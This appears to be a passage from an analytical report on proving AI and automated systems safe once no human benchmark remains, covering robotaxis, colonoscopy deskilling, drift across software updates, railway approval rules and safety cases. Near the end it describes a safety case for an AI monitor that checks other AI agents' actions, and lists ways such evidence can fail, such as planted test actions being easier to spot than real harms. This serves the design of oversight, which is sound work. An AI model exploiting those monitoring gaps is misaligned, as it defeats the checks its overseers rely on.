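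The standard had been in dispute for years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three options: that the vehicles be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposed careful and competent driving as the minimum, which it considers a higher standard than average driving because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It rejected an even higher standard, which nobody had defined and might delay the safety benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for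 automated vehicles*. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) report that when the consultation opened, the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier law from 2018.

The draft contains no numerical target, partly because of missing records. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce significant results, and the department admits that its collision statistics may not cover every crash. Some police forces have also had problems collecting the data. In any case, crash figures would arrive too late to help decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road.

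The department therefore proposes to assess behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. Any comparison with people should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Assessing behaviour avoids the need for a human crash rate, but assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will crash as rarely as one. Machines also make mistakes that careful people seldom make, such as driving into flood water, and an assessment modelled on a human driving test might not cover them. The yearly monitoring that the Act requires will have to detect any problems the assessment misses.

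The draft is also unclear about whether any group may bear extra risk. Under the principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which seems to allow a small increase, but the accompanying text rules out improvement at the expense of any group's safety. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other regulations should deal with it.

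In its report, the German commission says licensing is justifiable only if automated driving promises at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving, a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the commission doesn't consider unavoidable remaining risks a reason to keep the vehicles off the road. The rule doesn't specify how large the reduction must be or whether the comparison is with an average driver or a careful one.

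A summary published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, goes further than the commission and calls automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than people do. This treats causing fewer accidents as a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one. The commission wrote only that introducing such systems "may be" ethically required, and it denied that a general gain in safety could justify forcing people to use them.

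### Public demands for safer machines

A study in the journal Risk Analysis found that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, Claims Journal (2018) reported. Whether Waymo meets that standard depends on which crashes are counted. Its injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its own human benchmark. The IIHS study found that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, or about five times lower, Streetsblog USA reports, but its rate for all crashes was only about three times lower.

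In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver whose safety record was known. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. When the car or driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, people were more willing to ride with the human driver than in the self-driving car.

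Shariff and colleagues attribute these demands to two biases, a dislike of algorithms and an inflated opinion of one's own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer machines.

Some of that confidence may be justified. A minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate, so most people can be safer than average. Crashes involving alcohol, distraction or speeding account for up to 51% of American road injuries, so a sober, attentive driver who keeps to the speed limit could fairly claim that about half of injuries would disappear if everyone drove that way. But the bias is also real, because another of the surveys asked people to rank themselves against other drivers, where only half can be in the top half, and most still rated themselves too highly.

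People also underestimate the harm that human drivers do. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey in which 92% of respondents guessed too low when estimating how many people died or were seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the official figure. Someone who believes the old process is that safe will see little reason to replace it.

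The British government also commissioned six workshops with 84 people. Most rejected the average driver as a benchmark, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Support for the "careful and competent" standard rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The organisers had presented it as a "golden standard" well above average driving, which probably accounts for some of the rise. A few participants said machines should "make no mistakes", while others wanted to treat them as leniently as people. Participants distrusted evidence from manufacturers, and the largest group, 35 of the 84, put most trust in independent certification.

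People have concerns about automated transport that better crash statistics would not answer. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a national survey in which about 85% of respondents expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. A UT Austin survey found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and that as many want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong.

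Some margin of safety over human drivers is justified, because the estimated human crash rate may be wrong, a faulty update could affect every car at once, and careful drivers have more to lose by switching. But the margin should shrink as the evidence improves. If people still insist on a fivefold improvement after independent researchers have measured both rates well, the delay will lead to deaths, including those of people who would have accepted less. Even so, regulators can't just ignore such demands. Kalra warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, so she favours introducing the cars when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

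## How the human comparison disappears after automation

Comparing an automated system with either an average driver or a careful one requires knowing how people perform, which is harder to find out once a machine does the work. The old process may end and leave files that nobody can use. Its staff may lose their skill or rely on the same software that is being assessed. They may handle only the cases the software can't, or work in surroundings the software has changed. In most of these situations, an organisation can still produce a human error rate, but it no longer describes the old process.

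### Nobody left who works without AI

When some processes end, the evidence needed to check their past decisions disappears. Services Australia, for instance, could recalculate only some of the debts affected by income apportionment, because too little evidence remained.

More often the work continues, but nobody does it the old way. Between June and October 2021, Wenzhou Central Hospital in China phased in AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. From November the software ran on every machine, according to *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*. Researchers can compare results from before and after, but they have no unaided examinations from the later period to show what else changed. The US Veterans Health Administration kept some examinations unaided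 during the same period that others used AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of 42 randomly selected facilities with the software and 97 without it.

People may also refuse to work unaided. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has twice measured how AI affects experienced programmers' speed by randomly allowing or forbidding it for each task (METR 2026). In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August with 57 programmers, but others declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder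 too.

In the second study, programmers who had been in the first one took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. The study measured time, but the same refusals to work without AI would distort an error rate, since the unaided group would contain mostly work where AI makes little difference.

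### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. Doctors still did some examinations without AI after that because a trial switched the software on or off by date. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

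Nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed, so the study used the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

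A detection rate also falls if the patients have fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations with and without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The later unaided patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The study adjusted for age and sex, but it had no recorded reason for the examination in over a third of cases. The drop was also larger at the two centres that started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

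The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss of skill may have mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", the review's term for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding.

If the Polish doctors' detection rate without AI really fell after AI arrived, running both processes at once is a less reliable test than it seems. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was 3 points higher than their rate without it in the same months but 3 points lower than their rate before AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage in randomised trials of colonoscopy may come partly from control groups whose doctors had become worse at working without it.

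Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial could also have lost skill if they read scans for both groups. But screening in the control group found about the same share of cancers as German screening does, so a big loss of skill is unlikely.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

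| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first rate. The less experienced doctors gained practice during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the doctors had become worse only at finding these small polyps, the decline would appear only in the Polish figures.

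*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in unaided detection. The study analysed 4,712 patients, and half the examination rooms had AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the study team. Together, the follow-ups make a large, permanent loss of skill unlikely. A temporary loss remains possible among people who use AI on some days, and trials often measure their control groups under those conditions.

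Unaided performance can fall quickly in other tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Such short experiments can't show how a professional's skill changes over years.

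Losing a skill doesn't have to harm anyone. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade said, they no longer need to, because newer technology lets them treat many of those complications in other ways. Their patients may be no worse off, but a hospital staffed by such surgeons can't measure how well skilled open surgery would work for those patients.

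### People who share the machine's mistakes

People who use AI still make errors, so their error rate can be mistaken for that of people working without it. But their mistakes become more like the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 416 people who judged 3,957 items, for example by deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition people worked alone, and in another they saw up to three possible answers, with reasons, from Anthropic's model Sonnet. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer was taken as the group's judgment.

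| | Working alone | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| People right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People right, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items that people and Sonnet both got wrong | 22% | 28% |

The last row can be calculated from the others and Sonnet's error rate of 34.7%. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, had a similar effect. On the items Gemini got wrong, people were right 36.2% of the time when they worked alone and 21.8% of the time with its help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

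Overall accuracy would barely change, but auditors who check only the cases where people and software disagree would now miss errors on 28% of items, up from 22%. Capture–recapture estimates of the total number of errors would also be lower, because the two lists of errors overlap more. If the assisted answers became the reference standard for the next model, that model would be marked correct for repeating many of Sonnet's mistakes.

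How often people make mistakes with an assistant also depends on how good the assistant is. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by the researchers involved, describes their experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Misleading predictions caused mistakes even on cases that nurses without AI found easy. Measuring nurses while they use a good program therefore doesn't show how they would do without it.

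### Hard cases and changed surroundings

If software takes over the easy cases, people's error rate rises even though they handle each case as well as before. Suppose an office decides 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. Its staff get 1% of the easy cases wrong and 16% of the hard ones, which is 8 + 32 = 40 errors, or 4% overall. Software then takes over the easy cases and gets 2% of them wrong. That is 16 errors where the staff made 8, so the office's total rises from 40 to 48. But the recorded error rates are now 16% for people and 2% for software, so the software appears to make errors one-eighth as often as people do.

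Utah's prescription pilot divides the work similarly, with the system passing 28% of renewals to a physician. If those are the riskier renewals, comparing physicians' errors on them with the system's errors on the rest would make the system look safer than it is.

A new system can also change the outcomes it is checked against. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) discuss a blood test meant to detect cancer early. Its developers check its predictions against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. Once the test is in use, a positive result may prompt doctors to look harder for cancer, so the developers can no longer tell from the diagnoses what doctors would have found without the test.

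Human drivers increasingly share the roads with robotaxis. If cautious robotaxis also made people crash less, the human benchmark would improve and the robotaxis' advantage would appear to shrink. Waymo's share of traffic is still far too small for this to matter nationally, but it could matter in a city with many robotaxis.

### Comparing each version with the last

Once the human error rate is no longer available, developers can easily compare each new version of the software with the one before. If each version's error rate may be up to 10% higher than the last, the rate can reach 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the original after five updates, more than double after eight, and 3.1 times after a year of monthly updates. With a permitted increase of *m* per update, the rate after *k* updates can reach (1 + *m*)ᵏ times the original, even though every version passed its test.

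Drug researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. The Swedish mammography trial was one. Such trials are useful when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. But if drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C slightly worse than drug B, a chain of successful trials could end with a drug that hardly works. Statisticians call this gradual decline "biocreep".

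These trials also rely on the constancy assumption, that the old treatment still works as well as it did when researchers first proved its effect. Suppose an antibiotic once cured 80% of patients but now cures 60% because the bacteria have become resistant. A new drug that matches it today meets a much lower standard. A human reference system would weaken in the same way if doctors lost skill. A program that matched the Polish doctors' later detection rate of 22.4% would fall well short of the 28.4% they achieved a few months earlier.

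American regulation of medical devices allows similar chains. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg found dozens of earlier devices in the chain behind a hip implant that its maker had recalled. This case shows how long a chain can become, but a single case can't establish how often chains lead to unsafe devices. Substantial equivalence also has no general numerical margin, so the 1.61 calculation doesn't apply to it directly.

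Software can go through such a chain much faster than drugs or implants. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of medical AI agree a testing procedure in advance and then release updates without a separate review of each. One of the two simple versions of such a procedure that Feng and colleagues examined compares every update with the version currently in use, which allows errors to build up.

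The other approach always compares updates with the first approved version. This sets a minimum standard, but when many updates are tested, some that fall below it will pass by chance. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, a company that submits 20 of them will get one approved on average. A program that had improved a lot could also lose almost all of that improvement and still meet the standard.

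A series of updates can also increase one kind of error while reducing another. Under the rule Feng and colleagues propose, an update must be better on at least one measure and no more than slightly worse on the others. They mention ContaCT, software that found 87% of blocked arteries in brain scans and correctly cleared 89% of patients without one. Suppose five updates each lowered the first figure by two percentage points and raised the second by a fraction of a point. The software would then find 77% of blockages and miss 23%, up from 13%.

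### Whether the drift happens

The figure of 1.61 is the most that five comparisons permit, and it is very unlikely if the tests are good. A new version usually passes a non-inferiority test only if the results show with 95% confidence that it is within the margin. A version that is really 10% worse, exactly at the margin, would pass only about 2.5% of the time. One that is 5% worse would pass about 28% of the time if the test is large enough to pass an equally good version 80% of the time. Five versions in a row, each 5% worse than the last, would raise errors by 28% in total, so a slow decline is more plausible than a fast one.

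Soonawala and colleagues (2010) pooled 170 trials in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* and found that new treatments did about as well as old ones on average. That is evidence against a general decline from one treatment to the next, although a particular series of replacements could still get worse. Drug trials are also expensive, so companies have little reason to test a product they expect to be worse.

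Software updates are cheap, so a company can propose many of them. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, biocreep occurred regularly under the simple procedures, but stricter statistical controls limited it without blocking many useful updates. The simulated manufacturers could propose any change, including harmful ones, so the results show what a procedure would allow but not how often real companies propose harmful changes.

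Earlier safeguards against biocreep assume that the patient population stays the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these safeguards lose their guarantee when the population changes.

### Using a ten-year-old human error rate

Suppose a hospital tested its radiologists carefully in 2016 and found that they missed 10% of fractures. It then gave the work to software, which now misses 6%. The 10% describes a process that no longer exists, and whether it is still a useful benchmark depends on the question being asked.

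The 10% may be a good benchmark for whether the hospital has improved on its old process, provided the patients and the definition of a fracture are similar. Some of the improvement could come from sharper scanners, which would have helped the radiologists too. The hospital could rule this out by running the software on the 2016 scans, if it kept them and the software had not trained on them. Similarly, the ImageNet photographs were more useful than the 5.1% human error rate alone because later researchers could test people on them again.

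Whether patients would be safer with the software switched off depends on how well today's radiologists would do without it, not on the 10%. They may be out of practice and miss 15%. In the Polish results, detection with AI was lower than the doctors' old rate but higher than their current unaided rate, so the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions.

An archived figure can also stop being comparable with new ones. The adenoma detection rate is useful because patients of doctors who find more adenomas tend to develop bowel cancer less often later. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, argues that AI may break this link by drawing attention to tiny growths. In that study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI. Differences between the patients might explain this, since the study did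 not assign them at random. But if the letter is right, a 28% detection rate with AI would be a weaker sign of protection against later cancer than a 28% rate from ten years earlier. A change in reporting rules can also make old and new records harder to compare, as it did for American robotaxi crash reports in June 2025.

An old benchmark is safer to use when the gap is large. In the fracture example, the software's advantage would disappear if better scanners alone had cut the radiologists' misses by 40%, from 10% to 6%. If the software missed only 1%, the scanners would need to have cut misses by 90%. But even with a large gap, much else can change in ten years. In the Polish study, the two periods were only months apart, and it is unclear whether their patients were comparable.

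## How to justify a safety claim with no process to compare against

European railway rules cover how to approve a new system by comparing it with an old one and what to do when no suitable old one exists. They are useful outside railways because they set conditions that a reference system must meet before anyone may rely on it.

### The French rule

In France, a new metro or tram system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This principle is known as GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", or GAME in newer texts. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply it.

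The word "overall" lets a designer accept more risk in one part of the system in return for less in another, but the guide limits such trades. Hitting fewer pedestrians can't make up for a higher risk of derailment, because a derailment can kill many people at once. Designers also can't take credit for lives saved when travellers leave their cars at home. That benefit may be real, but the guide warns that counting it would make future systems less safe, because a tram could be far more dangerous than other trams and still be safer than driving.

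The reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record, and designers must account for any improvement in technical standards since it was built. Matching an unsafe old system isn't enough. Under a rule like this, the hypothetical Michigan agency whose staff got 90% of fraud findings wrong could not have been the standard for its own software.

The guide defines a good record as one in which no accident or near miss has revealed a safety defect. That works for derailments, which people rarely overlook. But in an office that doesn't log its mistakes, almost any process would have a good record after two years. GAMAB therefore depends on a high recording rate.

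The principle also doesn't guarantee improvement, since the result depends on which systems people choose for the comparison. DNV GL, a ship classification company, made this point in a 2015 review of safety rules across industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency. If no equivalent system exists, the principle can't produce a standard, and the French guide then requires an explicit analysis of the risks.

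### Three routes in European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) offers three ways to show that the risk from a significant change to a railway is acceptable:

1. Follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when people apply it correctly.
2. Compare the system with a similar reference system.
3. Estimate the risk explicitly and judge it against a stated criterion.

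The company proposing the change chooses the route and can use different routes for different hazards. An independent assessor checks the work but may not impose a route.

A safety claim based on a code of practice doesn't require an old error rate, but the code has to be right. The regulation requires codes to be widely recognised in the railway industry and relevant to the hazard. Those conditions are a weaker safeguard in fields where mistakes stay hidden. Australian welfare officers apportioned income for decades, and the practice was unlawful even though it was widely recognised within the department.

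For the second route, the reference must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, operating conditions and environment must also resemble those of the new system. If they differ, the company must show that the new system is still at least as safe, or justify the difference another way.

The third route is for hazards that the other two don't cover. Aviation faced such hazards with Concorde. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aircraft's advanced technology and complex systems hastened the need for general safety objectives, which designers then had to meet through analysis and tests.

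The railway regulation, as amended in 2015, includes numerical targets for failures of technical equipment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company does not have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million operating hours.

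By the rule of three, demonstrating the first target from operating experience would take three billion hours without a failure, or 600 years for a thousand trains each running 5,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from what they know about the parts and how backups protect against failures. That works for parts that fail at random, but a software mistake recurs whenever the same inputs do. Under the regulation, this is a systematic failure, and companies must control it through their design and quality processes as well as meet the numerical target.

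It also requires that small changes in the assumptions not lead to very different safety requirements. Many estimates of old error rates would fail that test. In the earlier example of a regulator choosing between two systems, system Y was an improvement if the old process had recorded 20% of its errors, but not if it had recorded 23%.

### A train driver as the reference

Human drivers are the obvious comparison for driverless trains, but their record is unusual because it leaves out most successes. Railways record collisions with obstacles on the track, but mostly don't record when a driver stopped in time. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often drivers fail.

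*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) uses 611 accidents from one European region to estimate how many collisions train drivers avoid, without records of the avoided ones. It assumes that drivers can never see an obstacle early enough to stop at night or on a curve, so every obstacle there leads to a recorded collision. The collision rate in those conditions therefore gives the rate at which obstacles appear. Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.6% of train running but 33.7% of the accidents. For the same amount of running, the accident rate there was 28% lower than elsewhere (95% range 16% to 40%), and the paper attributes this difference to drivers avoiding collisions. Across all conditions, it estimates that drivers avoided about 12% of collisions.

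If drivers sometimes stop in time at night, obstacles are more common than the method implies, and drivers avoid more than 28% of collisions. A driverless train that matched the benchmark would then be worse than a driver. But if animals, say, are on the track more often at night, the method credits drivers with avoiding collisions that would never have happened. In a rough check using the paper's figures, drivers avoid 24% of collisions on straight track in daylight when compared only with curves in daylight, and 35% when compared only with curves at night. That difference could be due to chance. The method also treats a driver who brakes hard and hits the obstacle slowly the same as one who doesn't brake at all.

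Four of the paper's six authors worked for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low human benchmark. But the paper's assumptions are explicit enough for a regulator to test, for instance by putting cameras on some trains and counting the obstacles.

### Limits based on the natural death rate

An absolute safety target does not require a human error rate. One such target in European railway practice, minimum endogenous mortality, is based on the risk of death at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten in developed countries. A new transport system must not add significantly to that risk.

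Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, give a baseline of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and a maximum increase of 1 per 100,000, a twentieth of the baseline. The railway standard EN 50126 uses a twentieth because people are normally exposed to several technical systems at once. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, use more recent German death rates and get a limit of about 2.5 deaths per million people a year, a quarter of the older limit. Haugen and Rausand count only deaths connected with technology, such as accidents at work, in transport or in sport, whereas Junietz and colleagues start from general mortality tables.

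The calculation contains several value judgements, although it looks objective. Someone chose to let the safest age group set the standard for everybody, and to let each system add up to a twentieth of the baseline risk. A person exposed to 40 systems that each just met the limit would face an added risk of twice the baseline. The target also becomes stricter whenever child mortality falls, even if the technology hasn't changed.

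A limit of this kind can rule out a very large improvement. Road crashes killed about 37,000 Americans in 2016, or roughly 115 per million people. If automated cars replaced every driver and cut deaths by 90%, crashes would still kill 11 to 12 people per million each year, slightly above the older limit and more than four times the newer one. The cars would easily satisfy GAMAB, since the existing system is so much worse.

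### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines a fixed limit with a duty to keep improving. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands.

| Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the guide requires |
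|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop or change the activity, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action, unless there is a reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk |

In the middle band, an organisation must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit, a term HSE quotes from a court ruling. According to Haugen and Rausand, the regulator multiplies the benefit by ten when the risk is close to the upper limit. If an analyst values preventing a death at $5 million, the organisation would have to spend up to $50 million, for a risk near that limit, on a safeguard that would prevent one death.

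The fixed limits matter less than this weighing of costs. HSE says the limits "rarely bite" because most industries keep risks well below them. The yearly risk of death for British construction workers in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, about a twentieth of the limit for workers.

The numbers in absolute safety targets are based partly on risks people had already accepted. HSE's limit for major industrial sites allows an accident that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. It comes from a study of the plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. *Safety Goals* (2009) similarly finds a social rather than scientific basis for comparing a nuclear reactor with all other causes of premature death instead of with other ways of generating electricity. An absolute target therefore reflects earlier decisions about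 acceptable harm, but applying it doesn't require the old process's error rate.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that ALARP may be both too strict and too lax for new technology. It can demand safeguards beyond what other standards would require. But if no practicable safeguard exists yet, a company could meet the duty while leaving a risk that the people exposed to it would reject. HSE's upper limits on the risk of death answer this second objection for deaths, but there is no equivalent number for false debts or wrongly refused benefits.

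An agency could still copy the structure by setting a limit on each applicant's chance of being wrongly refused, then requiring every further check unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the errors it would prevent. Someone would have to decide how much a wrongful refusal matters, and applicants should have a say.

### Safety cases for work that people never did

Showing that a system meets a safety target takes evidence, and one kind is rarely enough. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, a 2023 review of ways to structure safety arguments for automated driving, describes "safe enough" as "not just a number, it is an argument". A safety case, such as Waymo's, is an argument of this kind, made for a particular use in a particular environment.

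Suppose an AI developer wants a system to check the ten million actions its other AI agents take each day and block the harmful ones. No human team has ever checked that many. The developer could give people a sample and might find that they misjudge 1% of actions while the system misjudges 0.1%. Because there was no old process, this result only compares the system with people taking a test.

An error rate also leaves out volume. A system that takes 10 million actions a day with a 0.1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes a day, while a team checking 5,000 actions a day with a 1% error rate would make 50. DNV GL describes two ways of treating growth in volume. European railway rules keep the risk to each person from rising but let total harm grow with traffic. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, set the objective that the number of accidents caused by air traffic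 management should not rise even if the number of flights does, so the risk per flight has to fall as traffic grows. If the work was not done before, there is no earlier total to hold steady, and the developer needs an absolute limit on total harm.

People can also disagree about what would happen without the system. Even a mediocre checker reduces harm compared with running the agents unchecked, but the agents and the checker together add harm compared with not running the agents at all. A developer will prefer the first comparison, but it's only fair if someone has already justified running the agents unchecked. At a minimum, the developer should follow STREAM's advice for tests without a human baseline and justify the comparison it uses instead.

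A safety case for the checker could break the overall claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence in place of a comparison | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks most harmful actions | Harmful actions planted in ordinary traffic | Planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones |
| It misses few harmful actions of other kinds | People check a random sample of the actions it allowed | Rare harms may not appear in the sample |
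| A missed action does limited damage | Restricted permissions, and tests of whether staff can undo the damage | Staff cannot undo some kinds of harm |
| Staff would notice a fault quickly | Faults introduced on purpose, with a record of how long detection took | Testers only introduce faults they can imagine |
| Conditions still match the tests | Monitoring of traffic, and new tests for each version | Slow changes may go unnoticed |

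None of this requires knowing how well people would do the work. But a safety case can be convincing and still leave out the hazard that matters, and the developer, who usually writes it, has an incentive to look for evidence in favour. To counter this, the railway regulation requires a list of all reasonably foreseeable hazards and an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company.

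Writing the argument down at least exposes its assumptions. A safety case for Robodebt would have rested on the claim that a person's average income shows what they earned each fortnight, and the department had no good evidence for that.

### Keeping a reference process alive

Where people still do the work, an organisation can avoid some of these difficulties by preserving part of the old process.

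The most direct way is to keep sending some cases to people who work without the software. The organisation must choose these cases at random, so that people don't get only the hard ones. Their results show how well people do under current rules and with current cases. The organisation has to pay and train these people, and the benchmark becomes unreliable if they get too little practice or quietly use AI.

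The ethical objection to having people decide a sample of cases is that some applicants or patients get a process the organisation believes is worse. The objection is weak while nobody knows which process is better, since that is what the sample is for, but it becomes stronger as evidence builds up in favour of the software. One solution is for people to decide the sampled cases without their decisions taking effect. The software's decision stands unless a reviewer finds it wrong, so nobody loses anything by being in the sample. This works if a reviewer can judge both decisions from the file, but not if the right answer depends on what happens after the decision, as with a treatment or a loan. In that case, the organisation should keep the human share small, stop once it is clear which process is better, and avoid cases in which a mistake could do irreversible harm.

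A cheaper method is to keep a frozen set of old cases, with carefully checked answers and the original human decisions, and run every new version of the software on it. Comparing each version with the same human decisions prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each version is compared only with the one before it. But the set becomes outdated as laws and applicants change, and any mistake in the checked answers stays in the set.

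Developers can also end up fitting the software to the test set, even without seeing the answers. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 3%, on the same 1,500 cases. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will typically have a measured error rate of about 2.2% by luck. An outside body should therefore hold the cases and limit how often anyone can use them.

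Independent tracking of outcomes can reveal mistakes that nobody would find in the files. In breast screening, for example, interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) can reveal cancers that were missed. But tracking is slow, and for many decisions no later event reveals the right answer. The software may also change the outcomes, as the cancer blood test could.

Commercial aviation shows how good tracking can help make a new system safer over time. According to Junietz and colleagues, each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. Some of the early rates are based on few flights, so chance may have exaggerated the pattern. If the pattern is real, a claim that each new generation was safer would have been false at launch and true a decade later. Airlines and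 regulators could find and fix the faults because the industry strictly reports accidents and critical situations.

Finally, an organisation can put an expiry date on its human benchmark. A sensible rule might retire the figure after three years, or earlier if the law, the applicants or the definition of an error changes. The railway regulation similarly requires that a reference system still qualify for approval. Renewing the benchmark means measuring people again. If nobody does the work without software any more, the organisation will have to give up its comparative claim. It may be tempted to extend the date instead, particularly if the old figure supports its claim.

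### An agency automates 100,000 decisions

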